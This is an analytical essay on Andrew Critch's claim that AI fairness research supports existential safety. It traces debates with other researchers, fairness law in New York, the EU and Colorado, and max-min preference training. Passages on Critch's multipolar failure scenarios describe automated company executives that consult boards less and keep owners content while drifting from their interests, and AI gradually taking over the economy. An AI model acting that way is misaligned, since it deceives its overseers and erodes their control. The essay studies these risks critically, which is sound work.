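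Now suppose the systems are aligned, can make binding agreements, and must choose between two treaties. Under the first, both cities always hold back and each gets 3. Under the second, A pumps hard every second week while B always holds back, so A averages 3.5 and B 1.5. Both cities prefer either treaty to none. If the bargaining gives A's benefit five times the weight of B's, the systems choose the second treaty (5 × 3.5 + 1.5 = 19, against 5 × 3 + 3 = 18), and the total is 5 instead of 6. A good result therefore also depends on how much weight each party gets, which is a question of fairness. The weights also have to be legible, because if B can't check them, it may reject even the equal treaty, leaving both cities with 1.

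The example supports Critch's claim that alignment is not enough, but it concerns fairness between the parties the systems serve, which is closer to the work of Conitzer and colleagues on group decisions than to equal error rates. It also leaves open whether researchers have to solve the problem in advance. Cities can negotiate over water without AI, and an aligned adviser would tell each city what it would gain from a treaty. Critch anticipated a version of this reply. He accepted that an extremely well aligned system might rebuild itself to be more legibly fair, because its users would benefit, but he preferred to build compatible systems from the start.

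Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, saw a problem with relying on a few systems, each designed for one user. Somebody would have to decide which inputs represent the public fairly, and a powerful system might amplify any mistake in that decision. But Critch did not convince her that aligning AI with society should be the main focus. She thought the right focus depended on which problems people would solve anyway, how hard each one was, and how bad life would be for everyone else if a small group controlled aligned AI.

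### Learning what "fair" means

Shah accepted the idea of governance demands for the sake of argument and tried to show that it favours preference learning, which Critch had scored 1 out of 10. He expected most demands to require companies to give their systems a property described in ordinary words, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers must work out which behaviour counts as fair, turn that into a training signal, and make sure the system still behaves fairly in unfamiliar situations. The second step is close to preference learning, and the third is the aim of out-of-distribution robustness research, which Critch had also scored 1. William_S likewise doubted that people's exact preferences about fairness have a simple mathematical form, and guessed that systems would have to learn them.

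The lending criteria don't need any of this, since a bank can equalize error rates by counting errors. But if a language model writes job references, counting errors won't show whether it describes men and women fairly. Developers would probably have to ask many people to compare pairs of references and train the model on their answers. Even for classifiers, the measure of similarity that Dwork and colleagues call for might have to come from people's judgements.

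Critch replied to neither of them. William_S suggested one possible answer, that companies will make the necessary progress in preference learning anyway because they have other reasons to want it. A field can be essential and still deserve a low score if extra researchers add little. That answer is less convincing for fairness than for most products, because a company has stronger commercial reasons to learn what its customers want than to learn what a rejected applicant would consider fair.

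A commenter called Nisan applied Critch's reasoning to alignment research. If published methods make a demand harder to dismiss, better alignment methods could legitimize the demand that companies not sell products that do things literally nobody wants. Nisan added that alignment might also be a prerequisite for serving several people at once, such as by helping two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. He said he would believe Critch's claim if products that passed internal review and didn't immediately provoke lawsuits were already aligned well enough not to end the world, but he doubted they would be.

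Critch did not answer this either, which is a serious gap. One of his examples of a governance demand is that AI should not lead to human extinction, and alignment methods seem to serve that demand more directly than fairness methods do. He also did not reply when William_S asked for fuller examples of future demands that a lack of research would delay.

### How readers received the post

The post was well received, mostly for its ambition and clarity. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, curated it for the site and praised how comprehensively Critch had set out his reasoning, but said he wasn't yet sure which points he endorsed. In the site's later review of posts from 2020, Raemon attributed the emphasis on fairness to a difference in worldview. As he understood it, Critch expected advanced AI to arrive in many smaller pieces whose interactions would become hard to predict, so humanity's ability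 to govern itself mattered more than it would if a single system suddenly became dominant. Ben Pace voted strongly for the post in the same review, though he said he didn't really share its perspective.

Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, planned to tell his readers that he liked the post and broadly agreed with it as a guide to technical work on governance. He disagreed with Critch about which problems would be hardest. Shah had estimated about a 10% chance of an existential alignment failure if nobody worked on alignment for the sake of the long-term future. He was much more optimistic than Critch that society would manage the governance problems by default.

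Rosie Campbell, a former colleague of Critch's at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, was more enthusiastic. In *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), she singled out the link between technical research and governance, and quoted his claim that fairness and interpretability research legitimize AI governance. She worked on accountability and governance and was pleased to read how this work could help with existential safety, adding "though I'm biased of course!"

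### Critch after 2020

Several commenters had asked what disaster Critch had in mind if not a misaligned system. He answered in March 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out each step. In his main example, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and even their own boards can't tell whether they still serve people. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Another version reaches the same outcome with companies automating engineers before managers.

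Christiano replied that these companies were simply misaligned, because an aligned chief executive would tell the board what was happening and would not let the company's owners starve. He also doubted that holding human values would be such a large competitive disadvantage. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income in an economy where the average was 99% would lose only about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, they would lose only about 31%, since 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) is about 0.69.

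Critch answered that each board would tell its automated executive to consult it less often because rival boards were doing the same, though every board would wish the others would stop. Christiano still called a system misaligned if it kept its owners content while drifting away from what they really wanted, so the dispute was partly about what "misaligned" means. They disagreed in substance about where an additional researcher would do the most good, and Critch favoured work on helping companies and countries reach agreements. The post doesn't discuss fairness, but Critch said in the comments that the stories showed a need for research in areas including fairness, social choice and transparency. He also said that bargaining between AI-assisted parties involves a lot of fairness.

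Some people who take Critch's extinction scenario seriously still prioritize alignment. Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026) cites Critch's post as an account of how extinction could happen and recommends international limits on AI until alignment technology catches up.

Critch's clearest later statement about fairness is in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), where he called fairness, protection against bias, and employment "important and crucial to x-safety", meaning existential safety, and cited the 2020 post for this view. He wanted people to stop treating these issues as distractions from the risk of extinction. The 2020 post focused on what fairness research does for researchers and regulators. In 2023 he instead stressed that unfairness and unemployment damage the fabric of society, which people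 need in order to work together on shared dangers. By this argument, a fairness algorithm helps only as far as it makes society treat people more fairly.

Critch's forecasts explain why he cared so much about cooperation. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI system at 15% to 25%, and from interactions among many systems, each obeying its own users, at about 50%.

Critch (2024) argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field, including alignment and AI safety, is certain to help humanity, so researchers have to think about who will use their results and for what. For instance, an obedient system will also obey someone who asks for help building a dangerous one. The same reasoning applies to fairness research. A company could use a fairness method to treat people better, or to win approval for a product that is dangerous in some other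 way.

By October 2024, Critch's plans centred on industry. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%, with 35 percentage points from losing control of an early system and 50 from gradually handing the economy over to machines. He hoped to prevent the second outcome by strengthening industries that exist to serve people, such as healthcare, agriculture and education, and he had chosen to work in healthcare himself. He described his aim as "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", with humanity as a special interest group competing with machines. Filan had earlier used regulatory capture as an example of what can go wrong with governance demands.

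Critch also remained interested in the idea of sharing control. A copy of his CV in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, saved in April 2026, lists research on protocols for the joint ownership of AI systems and on open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read one another's code.

### Krueger's later position

Krueger has linked bias and extinction mainly through policy. In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, Krueger (2023) accepted that the risk of extinction is more speculative than pressing concerns such as bias, but argued that "the basic solution is the same" and called for a robust public discussion. People who worry about either problem could therefore support the same measures. This claim is weaker than Critch's because it doesn't require fairness research to make extinction less likely.

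He does share Critch's view that alignment is not enough. In a talk on *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he described a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy, and most of the risk falls on other people. He imagined a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the developer would bear almost none of that harm.

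Krueger has since turned to public campaigning. He founded Evitable, which Common Dreams' page *David Krueger* describes as a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI. In November 2025, he announced that it was hiring.

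## Fairness law and fairness research, 2021 to 2026

Critch expected published methods to make fairness rules easier to pass, and those rules to make other AI rules easier to pass. Governments have since adopted several rules against biased AI, so the demand he described was real. The best clue to whether fairness research helped bring about these rules is what they require companies to measure.

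### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first government in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

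Auditors report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool unless some other law prevents it.

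The impact ratio is a loose version of equal selection rates. It is decades older than fair ML and doesn't measure errors. The invented classifier in the first section flagged 50 people in one group of 100 and 32 in the other, with identical error rates. If its flags were job offers, its impact ratio would be 0.64. New York passed its law without using the error-rate measures that fairness researchers had developed, which supports Holtman's view that oversight doesn't have to wait for new algorithms.

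The oversight was weak. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules the other evidence. If two employers use the same software, the law can cover one and not the other, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer owed one, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Employers also have a reason to avoid an audit, because the fines come to at most $547,500 a year by their calculation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

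The published audits have problems too. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and the gaps can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also selects 4 of another 20 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the rate for women is 46 out of 120, or 38%, and the ratio falls to 0.77. For tools that score applicants, auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median. Those shares can be similar even if an employer interviews only the top 5% and nearly all of them come from one group.

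In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the responsible department to enforce its rules in general more aggressively, now that it has more money and staff.

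To fix these problems, the city needs a clearer definition of which tools the law covers, better data, and inspectors who check compliance. A better fairness algorithm would not fix them. Fairness researchers helped by exposing the problems, and Gerchick and colleagues presented their work at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. But they studied how the law worked in practice, after it had passed.

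### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is more demanding than the New York law. It applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 10 doesn't name a fairness metric, so developers still have to choose between the incompatible metrics that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe.

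These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment adopted that summer moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates.

The reasons for the delay are the best evidence in this record for Critch's mechanism. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed slow preparation by national authorities and the late arrival of technical standards, which are supposed to give companies solutions for complying. Companies lacked an agreed way to meet the requirement, and lawmakers gave them sixteen more months. This is close to Critch's prediction that a demand is easier to resist before solutions exist. However, researchers had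 published many ways to measure and reduce bias by 2026. Companies still needed an official decision about which methods would count, and publishing another method would not have supplied it.

The same amendment addresses a familiar problem in fairness research. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires data on who belongs to which group, and European law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it afterwards. The permission creates no duty for them to look for bias.

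The law comes closest to technical fairness work here. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the public interest in protecting people from discrimination, so it is hard to tell whether researchers persuaded them or both groups had noticed the same obvious problem.

### Colorado and the federal government

In 2024 Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination that placed obligations on AI developers (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). The state never implemented it. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the replacement, which covers automated decision-making, as narrower. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though enforcement is uncertain. xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and *Colorado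 AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended.

Colorado's attorney general has drafted detailed rules and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that parts of the draft were unworkable in practice, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Critch had expected companies to make this kind of argument. But on timing, the Chamber proposed a later deadline, a chance to correct violations and a published estimate of costs, none of which fairness researchers can provide.

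The federal government has moved against fairness rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which apply when a practice harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. The four-fifths rule is a test for this kind of harm. In July his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* limited agencies to buying language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. An order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a law that might force AI systems to produce false results.

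That last order complicates Critch's argument about precedent, because opponents of regulation used a fairness law to argue against state AI laws in general. Americans disagree much more about discrimination law than about whether humanity should survive, so a safety rule that relied on a fairness precedent could gain opponents it would not otherwise have.

### Approving the rule or the product

Critch worried that companies would plead ignorance to avoid regulation. Some critics of technical fairness work worry instead that companies will use it to show that their products are ready to sell. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that trying to remove bias from AI distracts people from asking whether a system should exist. For example, facial recognition has made more mistakes on darker-skinned faces. If engineers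 correct this, the police can watch darker-skinned people more effectively, which those people may not want.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues made a related argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They describe five "traps" for fairness researchers. One is to study an algorithm without the people who act on its output, such as judges who follow a risk score for some defendants and overrule it for others. Another is to forget that the best solution may not involve technology. Critch recommends this paper in his 2020 post, so he knew about the problem. He advises researchers never to overstate how complete their solutions are, which partly addresses it, but researchers don't control how companies advertise their work.

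When New York City's Local Law 144 took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues show that the audits the law requires can't prove this, though some employers and vendors have described them as if they could. Critics call this "audit washing". A company can publish a poor result, comply fully with the law and still advertise that an independent auditor has tested its tool.

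The two concerns are compatible, because a regulator can use a method to show that fairness is achievable, and a company can use the same method to show that it has achieved it. Which use matters more depends on the rule. If a law sets a threshold and inspectors check the figures, a company gains little by pointing to the method alone. New York set no threshold and checked poorly. The evidence supports the critics' claim that companies can use audits to make their tools look acceptable, but not their claim that the city would have restricted the tools more severely without audits. Industry lobbying also helped to narrow the law's definition of an automated tool, according to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. Filan had warned about this kind of influence on regulation.

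### Fairness researchers and safety researchers

Critch also hoped that fairness research would train people to work on safety for society as a whole. If it did, some of those people should by now be working with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, which includes fairness, write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject out of 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both.

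Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. About 83% of the links joined authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the category labels.

Their other main finding, that a few people connect the two fields, is less striking than it appears, because most research networks have a few very prolific people at the centre. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure is still 53% with shuffled labels. The division between the fields also looks less sharp given that 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both lists.

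These figures count against Critch's hope, but they don't refute it. Two researchers can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together, and Roytburg and Miller did not study citations. Their data start in 2020, so they can't show whether the gap was wider before then. "Safety" in their study also includes work on present-day problems, such as making models robust to unusual inputs, so probably fewer fairness researchers work on extinction risk than the overlap suggests.

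Some people have worked on both fairness and AI safety. Krueger, for example, co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) with Chan, Salganik and others, and presented it at FAccT. They ask fairness researchers to anticipate harm from systems that act with less human direction. They consider a system more agentic when people specify its task only loosely, and when it affects the world directly, pursues goals and plans over long periods. They expect some of the resulting harm to be widespread, slow to appear and worst for people whom the designers never considered. They add that calling a system agentic does not excuse the people who build it. The paper applies a habit from fairness research, asking who is harmed, to the type of system that worries safety researchers. Critch hoped for this kind of transfer, though Krueger was already working on extinction risk before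 he helped write the paper.

### Training one model for many people

Some of the clearest progress on AI that serves many people has come from a different area, the training of language models on human preferences. Developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts their choices, and then train the language model to score well on it. A single reward model blends everyone's preferences, so it can neglect a minority. Suppose 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another, and developers must choose between two ways for the model to behave, policies X and Y.

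| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the 70% group | 10 | 6 |
| Value to the 30% group | 0 | 5 |
| Average over all users | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 5 |

Training on the average selects X, which is worthless to almost a third of users. Max-min training selects the policy that is best for whichever group does worst under it, which is Y. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that maximizes the smallest of the groups' expected rewards:

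max over π of (min over g of R_g(π))

where R_g(π) is the expected reward of group g.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method groups people with similar preferences, fits a separate reward model to each group, and then trains the language model on the max-min objective. In experiments with two language models, it improved win rates by more than 16% on average compared with ordinary training, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making results worse for the majority.

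Max-min training can make the majority much worse off for a small gain to the minority, which these results don't show. If policy Y were worth only 1 to each group, the rule would still choose it over X, taking 9 from each member of the majority to give 1 to each member of the minority. The method also assumes that a score of 5 means the same thing for both groups. A group that reported low scores for everything would tend to get the policy it prefers, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

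Chakraborty and colleagues credit the objective to an egalitarian principle in social choice theory. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues had used a similar idea in fair ML, training classifiers to limit the worst loss of any group (*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, 2018). The rest of the method is preference learning, which Critch rated far below social choice. The method therefore supports his high opinion of social choice more than his case for fairness. It also supports Shah's view that systems that treat people fairly will have to learn what those people want.

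Its connection to extinction is weaker. ARCHES proposed shared control partly so that rivals would have less reason to race. The minority in these experiments are users who want different answers, and they don't oversee the model or have a rival one to build. Max-min training would discourage a race only if companies or governments trusted it enough to give up their own projects.

### Demands about extinction

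One of Critch's examples of a governance demand was that AI should not lead to human extinction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

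A lender told to equalize its error rates needs a method for doing so, but a company can comply with a ban by not building what is banned. Lawmakers instead need a definition of what they are banning and a way to catch anyone who builds it in secret. The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists, which is a complaint about the definition. Research on measuring what AI systems can do would help answer that complaint, and fairness research would not.

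Fairness research could still have helped indirectly by getting politicians used to the idea of regulating AI, but the timing gives this little support. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the federal government had spent more than a year attacking fairness rules, and Colorado had just replaced its law with a narrower one. The sponsors acted without a successful American precedent. However, Critch's claim was mainly about which demands become law, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

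Europe supports Critch's case better, because the AI Act combines rules on bias with rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Concern about fairness may have helped build support for the whole package. But the rules on general-purpose models came first, and Critch's argument would suggest the opposite order. They have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the bias requirements for hiring software are due to start.
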